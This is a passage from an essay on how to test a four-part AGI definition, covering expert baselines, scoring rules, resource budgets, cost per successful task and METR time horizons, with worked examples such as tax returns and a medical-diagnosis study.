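The best-known scale for setting the bar is in Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. A chess engine, for example, has high performance but almost no generality. The scale has five levels of performance above Level 0, which is for things that aren't AI, such as calculator software.

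| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | IBM's Watson |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | the grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
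| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The September 2025 version of the paper renamed Level 4, which used to be called "Virtuoso". A system that reaches Level 5 across a wide range of tasks counts as artificial superintelligence (ASI).

Morris and colleagues compare systems with "skilled adults", so they would rate a system's written English only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper, instead proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That is reasonable for the abilities the paper covers, such as attention and memory, which everyone uses, but it would set a very low bar for a profession. If one adult in a hundred prepares tax returns for a living, and all of them do it better than any amateur, then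 a system at the 99th percentile of the public only matches the weakest professional.

It is easy to mistakenly compare a system with people in general instead of people who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but by the paper's own rule the comparison should be with people who can draw. Compared with working illustrators, DALL-E 2 might well have been rated a level or two lower.

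The level that the four-part definition requires on this scale depends on what the tester means by experts. If they are a field's ordinary qualified practitioners and E(d) is their median score, the definition requires Level 2, "Competent". It requires Level 3, "Expert", if E(d) is the score of the top tenth, and Level 5 if the system must beat the best person alive. A system can therefore be better than the typical expert in a field without reaching the "Expert" level. The tax system, for example, did better than seven accountants out of ten, but Level 3 would require nine.

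The four-part definition requires more breadth than any of the levels. Morris and colleagues require a system to reach the threshold on most tasks. They decline to give a percentage, but expect it to be very high and probably less than 100. They also leave out physical tasks, because they think a body makes a system more general but isn't a prerequisite for AGI. A system that can't do plumbing could therefore be an Expert AGI on their scale and still fail the four-part definition. Both definitions require the ability to learn new skills, which Morris and colleagues include among the tasks that every general system on their scale must manage.

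The scale sets the percentiles, but Scientific American pointed out that the paper doesn't say which tasks to use or how to establish the human skill levels for comparison. Morris replied that finding the right tasks for comparing machines with people remains "an active area of research". In the four-part test, whoever sets E(d) has to choose the tasks and establish the human skill levels.

### Which people, and how many

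A tester can pick experts by their credentials or by their results, and should use results where a field has track records. In tax law, both methods pick mostly the same people, because those who can't do the work tend not to get or keep a licence. In other fields, credentials don't reliably indicate good results. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts and found that, on average, they did worse than simple rules for extending past trends. A system could therefore beat those experts just by applying such rules.

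Group size matters most when the bar is the best human. The top score in the group of ten accountants was 98, but among a thousand, somebody would probably get all 100 right. So the bar rises as the tester recruits more people, and a system that passed could later fail without having changed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* prefers the 99th percentile to the maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. A larger sample makes the median more precise but doesn't systematically raise it.

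A tester can also accidentally set an impossible bar by combining the best answer that any of the ten accountants gave to each return. The combined score is close to 100 out of 100, because all ten rarely get the same return wrong. But no accountant achieved that score, and no team could unless it knew which of its members was right.

Motivation is harder to control. An accountant filling in a practice return for a study doesn't risk losing a client over a mistake, as they would with a real return. Low stakes and an unfamiliar setting both lower E(d), which makes the system look better by comparison. Paying experts for correct answers helps, but using work they did for real clients helps more, where the clients allow it.

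### What the experts may use: the diagnosis study

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that shows how much all this can change a result. They tested MAI-DxO, a system that runs several AI agents as a simulated panel of doctors. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), earlier medical AI usually gets the patient's symptoms, lab results and scans all at once. MAI-DxO instead decides what to ask about the patient's history and which tests to order, then uses the results to revise its hypotheses and orders more tests if it needs them.

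The main test used 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO got 83% right, while general physicians got 22% without reference materials and 36% when they could consult textbooks and online references.

So the system was nearly four times as accurate as the physicians when they couldn't look things up, and a little over twice as accurate when they could. Doctors do look things up in practice, so 36% is the better baseline. An earlier version of the study, from 2025, only tested physicians who couldn't look things up. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the study's 21 American and British generalists, working without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, correctly diagnosed 19.9% of the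 cases, against the system's 85%. A good part of that gap reflected how much medicine a person can remember.

The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of tools. Medical journals publish cases because they are strange, so doctors can be expected to do badly on them. On data from American emergency admissions, the system got 80% right and physicians got 47%, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). The system did about equally well on the journal cases, but the physicians did much worse on them. A tester can make almost any system look superhuman by choosing tasks that people find hard, or hopeless by choosing tasks they find easy. The tasks should therefore match the field's real caseload, with rare cases included about as often as they occur.

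It is also unclear whether these physicians were the relevant experts. 박 reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams, while the study's physicians were internists and general practitioners. Il Sole 24 Ore's *L'AI di Microsoft supera i medici nei test. Quanto manca alla corsia?* (2026) likewise lists the comparison with specialists among the things researchers still have to check.

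This seems right, but it's harder to fix than it looks. A cardiologist may be no better than a generalist at recognising a rare parasite, and sending the case to an expert in tropical disease reveals much of the answer. The fair baseline is probably what a good hospital does: start with a generalist who can look things up, phone colleagues and refer the patient on. That study would be expensive. The evidence is strong that MAI-DxO beats generalists at simulated cases, but E(d) on the hardest cases will stay unknown until someone runs such a study. Microsoft is preparing a study of the system alongside clinicians at a Boston hospital, which should at least remove the doubt about relying on simulated cases.

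There is no agreed rule for which tools human experts may use when they are compared with an AI. A reader commenting on Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* objects to every definition based on human ability, because that ability varies by orders of magnitude with the tools and time allowed. A mathematician does far more with pencil and paper than without, and more again with mathematical software. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people in a baseline study at least the tools that the AI is expected to use. Morris and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that the answer depends on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would rather compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none, because the driver with aids is the realistic alternative.

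Letting experts use their normal tools, for realism, causes a problem when those tools include AI. If the tester lets accountants use the system being tested, an accountant who knows when to trust it will do at least as well as the system alone, so the system can never clearly win, however good it gets. The tester can avoid this by freezing the experts' tools on a set date, as with the list of fields, and excluding the system and its close relatives. The experts can then use everything that was normal in their work before the system existed.

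### What counts as a win: the forecasting contests

Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison than medicine because people and machines answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the top ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The professionals led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by about 20 in the second quarter of 2025.

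The bots' average score was lower than the experts', so on a literal reading of S(d, B) ≥ E(d) they failed to beat them. But the gap of 0.26 is tiny compared with how much the scores vary from question to question. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points in each direction, so the bots could be several points ahead or behind. The contest is good evidence that they are no longer 20 points behind, but it can't rule out a three-point deficit, so it doesn't show that the teams are equal.

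The tester therefore needs to decide what counts as a win before the results come in. A strict rule would require the system's whole margin of error to lie above the experts' score, and the bots fail it. A looser rule would require only that the system not be worse than the experts by more than some amount that would matter in practice. Whether the bots pass this rule depends on the amount, and with a limit of ten points they do. The looser rule seems more sensible for the four-part test, because a client doesn't care about a difference too small to notice, but the tester may be tempted to choose a generous limit after seeing the results.

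The result also changes when individuals are compared instead of teams. When Wilson ranked every bot and professional separately, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the previous season. The makeup of a team matters too. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than a team of the top ten bots, finishing about 12 points per question behind the professionals.

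The definition is about a system, and it seems fair to count ten bots from different developers as one if somebody packages them so that a user asks one question and gets one answer. The running costs of all ten would then count against the system's budget. It isn't obvious that such a group is a single system, but the same objection would apply to the panel of agents inside MAI-DxO, which Microsoft built as a single product. The package's makers would have to pick the ten bots before seeing which ones did well.

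AI forecasters look even better in an open contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot leading the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026 with 661 points, while the best human was second with 621. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but he also says that a year earlier he thought language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He also cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on its own benchmark, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable.

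So in one summer, AI led an open forecasting contest, tied with a team of professionals, and lost to the four best professionals when each forecaster competed alone. In forecasting, AI is therefore close to passing, or has already passed, a bar set at the typical professional, but the best bots have not yet passed one set at the best professional.

### Tests built from professionals' work

Most fields have no equivalent of a forecasting score, so people have to judge the work. Two tests from 2025 used human judges to assess tasks taken from real professional work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* cites both as examples of evaluations that can help predict economic impact, because its own tests of mental abilities can't predict it by themselves.

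OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's version with the human one without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons.

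The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in areas such as animation, architecture and game design. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best system at launch met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

Those two figures came out about a month apart, and they are too old to be evidence about the systems of late 2026. Both tests compared AI with paid professionals, but they gave very different impressions of how close AI was to the expert bar. GDPval's tasks took a professional about seven hours on average and came with clear instructions and the necessary files. The Remote Labor Index's projects took about 29 hours on average, and many of them needed video, 3D models or other formats that language models of the time handled badly.

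A "matched or beat" score counts ties as successes, so it can exceed 50% even when the AI is no better than the human. Suppose judges prefer the AI's work in 40% of cases, prefer the human's in 40% and can't decide in the other 20%. Each then "matched or beat" the other 60% of the time, although the two are level. Counting each tie as half a win is safer, because the AI then scores 50% when it is level with the human.

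A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A system could beat an accountant in 90% of comparisons by preparing slightly neater tax returns, yet not be worth hiring because in the other 10% it invents deductions that bring the client large penalties. In fields where one bad mistake can outweigh many small improvements, the tester should score the consequences of the work as well as the judges' preferences.

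### How high should the bar be?

Critics who reject any definition that most humans would fail think AGI shouldn't be compared with experts at all. They object partly to phrases like "anything a human can do", which sounds like an ordinary human standard but requires the abilities of a genius, because humans include Einstein. Commentators then call AI that meets this standard "human-level" and say it is a long way off, although almost no human would meet it either. As a result, the critics argue, the public doesn't notice how far AI has already come. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, similarly calls moving the goalposts of AGI towards superintelligence "the biggest mistake" that independent commentators keep making.

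Todd counters that beating randomly chosen people isn't very interesting, because employers hire people who have specialised in the job. A layperson's score in tax law or surgery is close to zero, so a system that beats it may still be useless or dangerous.

The consequences that make people care about AGI also seem to depend on expert performance. Developing new drugs, for example, takes more than the median adult's grasp of chemistry. Morris and colleagues expect widespread job losses to become likely around the Expert level, as machines become able to replace workers in more industries. They expect most of the extreme risks to emerge at the Exceptional level and above.

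Each side thinks the other's bar will make people complacent. Those who want a low bar worry that a high one lets everybody ignore AI until it is too late. Todd worries that if AGI is already here under a low bar and life goes on much as before, people will conclude that AGI was never a big deal and won't be ready for systems that can do nearly everything a skilled person can.

Both worries are plausible, but they concern the effects of a word and don't help much with choosing E(d). A baseline of laypeople, such as the "well-educated adult" of *A Definition of AGI*, doesn't help someone decide whether a system could take over experts' work. The complaint about geniuses is a good one, though, and counts against using the best human in each field.

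The median practising professional avoids both problems. A client who picks an accountant at random from the register can expect roughly this standard, and testing a few dozen people per field is enough to estimate it reasonably well. It also corresponds to the Competent level, which Morris and colleagues consider the best match for many earlier definitions of AGI. The tester should still publish the full spread of the experts' scores, so that a reader who prefers the 90th percentile can see whether the system would have passed.

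### Is this really superintelligence?

Even if the bar is the median professional, no single person could meet it in every field. A machine that could might reasonably be considered either an AGI or something more advanced.

Some writers would call a system that meets the four-part definition superintelligence rather than AGI. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a commentator's running estimate of progress, reserves "AGI" for a machine at the level of the average human and defines artificial superintelligence as one at the level of an expert in practically any field.

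Some of the people who made the term AGI popular would probably agree. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Musser talked to Ben Goertzel, who had always expected machines to surpass people. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel says. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says that many people who now use the term AGI mean what he would call ASI. He treats the level of intelligence as separate from generality, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general although they could barely put a sentence together.

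A system can attempt every task and do most of them badly, so someone deciding whether to rely on it needs to know its level of performance as well as its breadth. Morris and colleagues raised this problem in objecting to an earlier essay by Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig. They argue that if a language model can write code but isn't reliably correct, its generality isn't yet good enough. If "AGI" means only generality, the expert bar doesn't belong in the definition, but users still need to know both level and breadth, whatever the combination is called.

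Whether the combination amounts to superintelligence depends on E(d). Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to *greatly* exceed human performance. A system that only matches the median expert in each field doesn't do this in any single field. In tax law, for example, half of all accountants are at least as good. The AI Futures group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses definitions, listed by Todd, that separate a system as good as the top experts from one far beyond them.

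| Term | How well the system must do | On what |
|---|---|---|
| Four-part definition, median baseline | at least as well as the median professional | every field on the list |
| ASI in *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* | as well as an expert | practically any field |
| "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" (AI Futures) | at least as well as top experts | virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI on the scale of Morris and colleagues | better than all humans | a wide range of non-physical tasks |
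| ASI (AI Futures) | ahead of the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional | virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | far better than humans | virtually all domains of interest |

The AI Futures definition of ASI has the merit of giving a number, but ordinary tests may not be able to measure it. Among the ten accountants, the best score was 98 and the median 92.5, a gap of 5.5. An ASI would have to beat the best accountant by twice that gap, or 11, which is impossible because it would mean getting 109 out of 100 returns right. A test that is hard enough to rank accountants may be far too easy to distinguish a very good system from a superintelligent one. Making that distinction requires tasks with no maximum score, such as finding savings that no accountant has found.

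The four-part definition with a median baseline does not require superintelligence, but the first system to meet it will probably be superintelligent in many fields. AI systems have jagged profiles, with abilities far above human level in some fields and below it in others, and a system meets the definition only when its worst field reaches the baseline. By the time its bookbinding is as good as a professional's, its mathematics may have been beyond any human's for years. It could also combine fields that no one person has mastered, and work on a problem in, say, both shipping law and marine biology without consulting other experts.

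The tester should report not just whether a system "is an AGI" but also which baseline it met and in how many fields it beat the best person tested. A system that matches the median professional in every field calls for very different precautions from one that far exceeds every human in half of them.

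## Fixing the resource limits

Once the tester has a list of fields and an expert baseline for each, the last step is to set the budget, B. A time limit by itself allows almost any amount of computation. If the system gets the same three hours that the accountants in the tax example took over a return, a company can run ten thousand copies of it side by side in that time. The tester therefore has to decide which resources to count, how much of each to allow, and whether a system that uses less than the limit should get extra credit.

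### Why computation can't be free

If computation were unlimited, the easiest way to build a general intelligence would be to try every possible answer until one worked. Suppose the task is to find a mathematical proof that a computer can check, and the shortest proof is 100 characters long in an alphabet of 50 symbols. A program of a few lines, with no mathematical knowledge, can generate every string of that length and stop at the first valid proof, so it never fails. But there are about 10¹⁷⁰ such strings. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about 10¹⁵² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

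The same trick works for acting as well as for answering questions. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes AIXItl, a cut-down version of the theoretical agent AIXI. At every step, AIXItl goes through all computer programs up to a set length and running time and follows the one with the highest expected reward. A computer could run it in principle, and it would be enough if computation were unlimited, but Goertzel calls it completely infeasible in practice.

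*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) uses this argument against definitions that ignore time, including Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. The paper points out that if exhaustive search counts as intelligent, building an intelligent system looks much easier than it is.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also give the case for leaving time out. Psychologists distinguish tests of speed from tests of what a person can do given enough time. They put intelligence tests in the second group, because less intelligent people seem unable to solve many hard problems however long they get. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think this is probably true, but they doubt that speed and intelligence are independent. A system that finds a reasonable action quickly, and improves it when it has more time, seems more adaptable than one that produces nothing useful for hours.

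The argument for limiting resources in the four-part definition is simpler. A machine that needs a century for each tax return is useless, just as an accountant that slow would be.

### Resources as a divisor

One way to account for resources is to divide a system's results by the resources it used. Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization" began as a proposal of this kind. He measures optimization in bits, by how rare it is for a possible outcome to be as good as the one achieved. An outcome in the best half counts as one bit, one in the best quarter counts as two, and each further bit halves the fraction again. Intelligence would then be the number of bits divided by the resources used, in any domain the system faces.

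Natural selection has designed eyes and wings, but it took billions of years. Yudkowsky wanted to divide by some measure of resources so that his definition wouldn't make natural selection look as intelligent as human engineers. He thinks engineers would produce overwhelmingly better designs if they had 3.85 billion years and could run 10⁴⁴ experiments.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that simply dividing by resources "makes little sense". He preferred a production function, which gives the output for every combination of inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky largely concedes the point and calls the division "very naive". He imagines one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations, and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations. But 40 bits means finding one outcome in about a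 trillion, and 80 bits means finding one in about a trillion trillion, so the second mind may well be much better designed. Yudkowsky settles for ranking minds by how well they perform with the same resources, and accepts that this may leave some pairs unranked.

Dividing by resources also requires a single number, but computing time, memory and energy come in different units. Market prices are the obvious way to combine them. Yudkowsky objects that this only passes the problem to whoever sets the prices, and that "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations." His objection matters for measuring the intelligence of a whole economy, but much less for testing whether a machine can do an accountant's job, because the client has to pay the market price whether or not it is sensible.

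Goertzel turned the idea into a formula, which he first published in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He calls the result "efficient pragmatic general intelligence":

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(T) × η(Q) × V / Q, summed over every μ, g, T and Q

- π is the agent, and Π(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment and ν(μ) is its weight.
- g is a goal, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of that goal in that environment.
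- T is a period of time. τ(T) is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of that length, and 0 if it doesn't.
- V is the reward that the agent can expect when it pursues g in μ over T.
- Q is an amount of resources, with time, memory and energy rolled into one number, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount.

The formula extends universal intelligence in two ways. The tester chooses the weights, so tax law can count for as much as a children's game. Dividing by Q also gives an agent a higher score if it gets the same reward with fewer resources.

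The formula can also reward giving up. Suppose a worker always spends 100 units of resources on a task and earns a reward of 1. Its score is 1/100, or 0.01. A quitter tosses a coin before starting. On heads it does what the worker does, and on tails it stops after 1 unit and earns nothing. Its expected reward is 1/2, and its average 1/Q is (1/1 + 1/100)/2, or 0.505. Their product is about 0.25, so the quitter scores about 25 times as high as the worker, although it never earns a higher reward.

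The mistake is to average rewards and resource use separately. If the tester instead divides each attempt's reward by the resources it used, then averages the results, the quitter gets 0.005, half the worker's score, which seems right.

Even the repaired version can score guessing too highly. A program that answers "no" to every yes-or-no question may be right half the time while using almost no resources, and as its resource use approaches zero, its score grows without limit. Goertzel mentions an alternative that avoids this by treating low resource use as a separate goal alongside performance, instead of dividing by resource use. One system is then clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. This resembles Yudkowsky's fallback and also leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

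### Resources as a cap

The tester can set a resource limit, rather than dividing, and measure how well the system does within it. The four-part definition works this way, since S(d, B) is the system's score within budget B, and using less than B does not raise the score.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a well-known definition of AGI that limits the time human experts have when a system is compared with them. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI has to beat experts at tasks such as recognising objects in pictures and answering trivia questions. A one-hour AGI has to beat them at sitting exams, diagnosing patients and giving legal opinions. The tasks for a one-month AGI include founding a company and becoming proficient in a new field, and a one-year AGI would have to beat experts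 at basically everything. When he published the idea in 2023, Ngo thought that existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

He extends the scale to groups, defining a (t, n)-AGI as a system that beats any n people working together for time t. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year.

This is useful because it lets a tester report partial progress between "is an AGI" and "isn't". It also makes clear that the expert baseline depends on time. An accountant with ten minutes per return won't get 92 out of 100 right. But Ngo deliberately leaves out how much computation the AI uses, because he expected that a system able to do a task at all could almost always do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power. Even if he is right, that share can still cost far more than an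 expert, so a tester applying the four-part definition also needs a limit on the machine's resources.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe apply the limit to whoever takes the test. They wanted a single test that could be given to people, animals and machines without knowing in advance how clever or fast the subject is. Their "anytime" test can stop at any moment and still give a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

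1. The subject gets a very simple environment and one microsecond to act in it.
2. The test records the average reward, which lies between −1 and 1. Acting at random earns 0 on average.
3. If the reward was positive, the next environment is more complex. If it was negative, the next one is simpler. The size of the change depends on the size of the reward.
4. The time allowed grows by half, and the subject moves on to an environment that it hasn't seen before.
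5. When the test stops, the score is the average reward over all the environments.

Several details of the measure are meant to prevent cheating. A subject might fail on purpose to get back to easy environments, but a small failure makes the next environment only a little simpler, and a large one loses the subject a lot of reward. A subject might also act at random until it gets lucky and then stop, so the measure gradually discounts good results if the subject does nothing afterwards.

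Scores on this test depend heavily on speed. Someone who needs about a second to act can do nothing in the first 34 rounds, which take two seconds in total. A one-minute test has 42 rounds, and the person could act in only eight of them, so their score could be at most 0.19. A machine that reacts within a microsecond could score close to 1.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe correctly say that speed matters less the longer the test runs, but its effect shrinks slowly. The same perfect person could score at most 0.43 after a day, and only about 0.54 after a year. They also describe a version that counts the subject's moves instead of measuring time, for testers who don't want to measure speed. For judging professional work, a limit based on how long experts take seems better than either version, because work such as preparing a tax return doesn't need to be done in a microsecond.

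### How the two methods disagree

Dividing performance by cost can rank two systems in the opposite order from capping the cost. Suppose a cheap system gets 60 out of 100 tax returns right at $2 a return, and a costlier one gets 95 right at $100 a return. An accountant who charges $100 an hour and spends three hours on each return costs $300 a return and gets 92 right on average.

| | Cheap system | Careful system |
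|---|---|---|
| Correct returns out of 100 | 60 | 95 |
| Cost per return | $2 | $100 |
| Correct returns per dollar | 0.30 | 0.0095 |
| Result with a cap of $300 | fails | passes |
| Result with a cap of $50 | fails | fails, because it can't finish |

Dividing performance by cost makes the cheap system about 32 times as intelligent as the careful one. With a cap of $300, the cheap system fails and the careful one passes. Clients would mostly agree with the cap, because a wrong tax return can cost them far more than the $98 they saved by using the cheap system.

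A weakness of a cap is that the verdict can depend on exactly where the tester sets it. The careful system passes with a cap of $101 but not with one of $99. Publishing the score at several budgets reduces this problem and shows how much a system improves when it can spend more. Hanson's production function would contain the same information.

The tester should also let each system use the whole budget. The makers of the cheap system could run it 150 times on every return for $300 and submit the most common answer. That answer would nearly always be right if the system's mistakes were independent, but a system tends to misread the same rule in the same way every time, so the gain would be smaller.

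Dividing is still useful for choosing between systems that have already passed. If two systems beat the accountants, the cheaper one is the better choice.

### Scarcity as part of intelligence

The AI researcher Pei Wang, whom Xu quotes, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's surroundings with "insufficient knowledge and resources". On this view, a mind with unlimited time and complete knowledge would not need intelligence, because it could look up or calculate the best thing to do.

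Xu's own definition uses "limited" where Wang's uses "insufficient". Every real system has limited resources, but a program with limited memory can still have more than enough for its one job. Xu chose the weaker word to define intelligence in general because he wanted to include ordinary machine learning. For general intelligence, the difference mostly disappears, because a system in an open environment, where anything may change and nobody has listed the problems in advance, will always run short of knowledge and resources. It will also have to choose sensibly what to forget, which Xu thinks researchers overlook when they assume unlimited memory.

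Xu also rejects brute-force search, though for a different reason from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe. He says it isn't intelligent because it can't learn, however good it is at solving hard problems. By the same standard, he says, a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence during training but none afterwards.

Bennett, in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, builds on Wang's definition. He calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete all the tasks the other can and some more. He intends this to cover both how fast a system can adapt and how much energy it needs. Like Yudkowsky's fallback, this comparison leaves two systems unranked if each can do something the other can't.

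Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, mostly agree with Wang, but describe two kinds of intelligent system that his definition might exclude. One is the Resilient Expert, which never runs short of knowledge or methods. Their example is a navigating bee, which uses landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on overcast days and a running record of its own movements. A bee rarely lacks what it needs to navigate, yet its range of methods seems to be that of an intelligent animal.

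The other is the Fragile Genius, whom Crosby and Shevlin imagine as a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably get food, clothes or even music paper. The composer copes badly with scarcity and depends entirely on other people, but it would be odd to deny that the composer is intelligent. They add that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, since few people could find food or build a shelter without modern technology and the knowledge that others have accumulated.

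Crosby and Shevlin conclude that the definition should give more weight to the difficulty of the tasks a system can do. The four-part definition already does that through the expert baseline. It also doesn't require resources to be scarce, because a budget only limits how much a system may use. A Resilient Expert with ample resources for every task meets the resource condition if it stays within the limit.

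Both cases still show what a tester might forget to count. The Resilient Expert acquired its abilities through what Crosby and Shevlin call expensive investments, made before anyone tested it. The Fragile Genius relies on help, and an AI system may similarly need a person to collect the files, rewrite the instructions and help it when it gets stuck. A tester who leaves out that person's time will underestimate the resources the system uses.

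### What a successful task costs

The simplest fair budget is what the client would otherwise spend on an expert. Suppose an expert would charge $800 for 8 hours of work. Each attempt by an AI system costs $50, checking the result costs another $100, and 40% of attempts succeed. A success takes 2.5 attempts on average, so it costs 2.5 × $150, or $375, which is within the budget.

The developer also spent $1 billion on training the model. If the model completes 100 million tasks of this size in its lifetime, each one's share is $10, and the total is $385. In general:

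Cost per success = (attempt + check) / success rate + training / number of tasks

The result depends heavily on the success rate and the number of tasks. The table's last three columns divide the $1 billion training cost among 100 million, 10 million and 1 million tasks.

| Success rate | Training left out | $10 of training per task | $100 of training per task | $1,000 of training per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
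| 10% | $1,500 | $1,510 | $1,600 | $2,500 |
| 20% | $750 | $760 | $850 | $1,750 |
| 40% | $375 | $385 | $475 | $1,375 |
| 80% | $188 | $198 | $288 | $1,188 |

With $10 of training per task, the system is cheaper than the expert if it succeeds more than 19% of the time. With $1,000 per task, it isn't cheaper even if it always succeeds. At a success rate of 20%, the system costs less than the expert if the tester leaves out training, and more if the tester spreads the full training cost over 10 million tasks. If the tester counts half of that training cost, the cost is exactly $800.

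There are good arguments both for and against counting the cost of training. A client deciding whom to hire for the next job doesn't care what the developer spent last year. But someone who wants to know whether machines can replace experts in general should count it, because nobody would train the next model without expecting to recover the cost. An accountant's hourly fee also partly repays years of study, so leaving out the machine's training while including the accountant's would favour the machine. However, the developer's $50 charge may already cover some of the training, and adding the full cost would count that part twice. It seems best to give the cost both with and without training, and to state how many tasks the training cost is divided among.

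The example also assumes that the checker catches every failure, that the expert's work needs no checking, and that checking is quick. If the expert is right 92% of the time and the work needs a $100 check, each expert success costs $978 instead of $800. If checking takes half as long as doing the work, as it does in some fields, each check costs $400. A success by the AI system then costs $1,125, more than the expert's, even though an attempt still costs only $50.

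The most doubtful assumption is that every new attempt has the same 40% chance of success. If it does, at least one of the five attempts the system can afford within the $800 will succeed about 92% of the time. But evidence from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, suggests that this isn't true of real tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

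In the extreme case, the system always succeeds on 40% of the tasks and never on the other 60%, so trying again is pointless. The client would do better to pay $150 for one attempt at each task and send the failures to the expert. The average cost is then $150 + 0.6 × $800 = $630 a task, which is still $170 less than using the expert alone. But the system completes only 40% of the tasks by itself, so it fails the four-part test at any price.

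### Time horizons

METR's main measure, the time horizon, uses human working time to describe how difficult a task an AI can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task. From the results it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

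Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

The horizon, like Ngo's t, measures human time and doesn't show what resources the AI used. METR says that it is a common mistake to read the horizon as how long an AI can work by itself. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

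In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new tests of public models and warn that the models' abilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports the results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models still do worse than people on work that requires judgement and has no checkable answer.

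If a working week is 40 hours and b is 1, the curve gives an 83% chance of success on an 8-hour task. The 40% in the cost example would then be too low for software, although it may be too high for other fields. On the same curve, raising the required success rate from 80% to 99% cuts the longest task the agent can handle from 10 hours to 24 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

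The exact length of a horizon is quite uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

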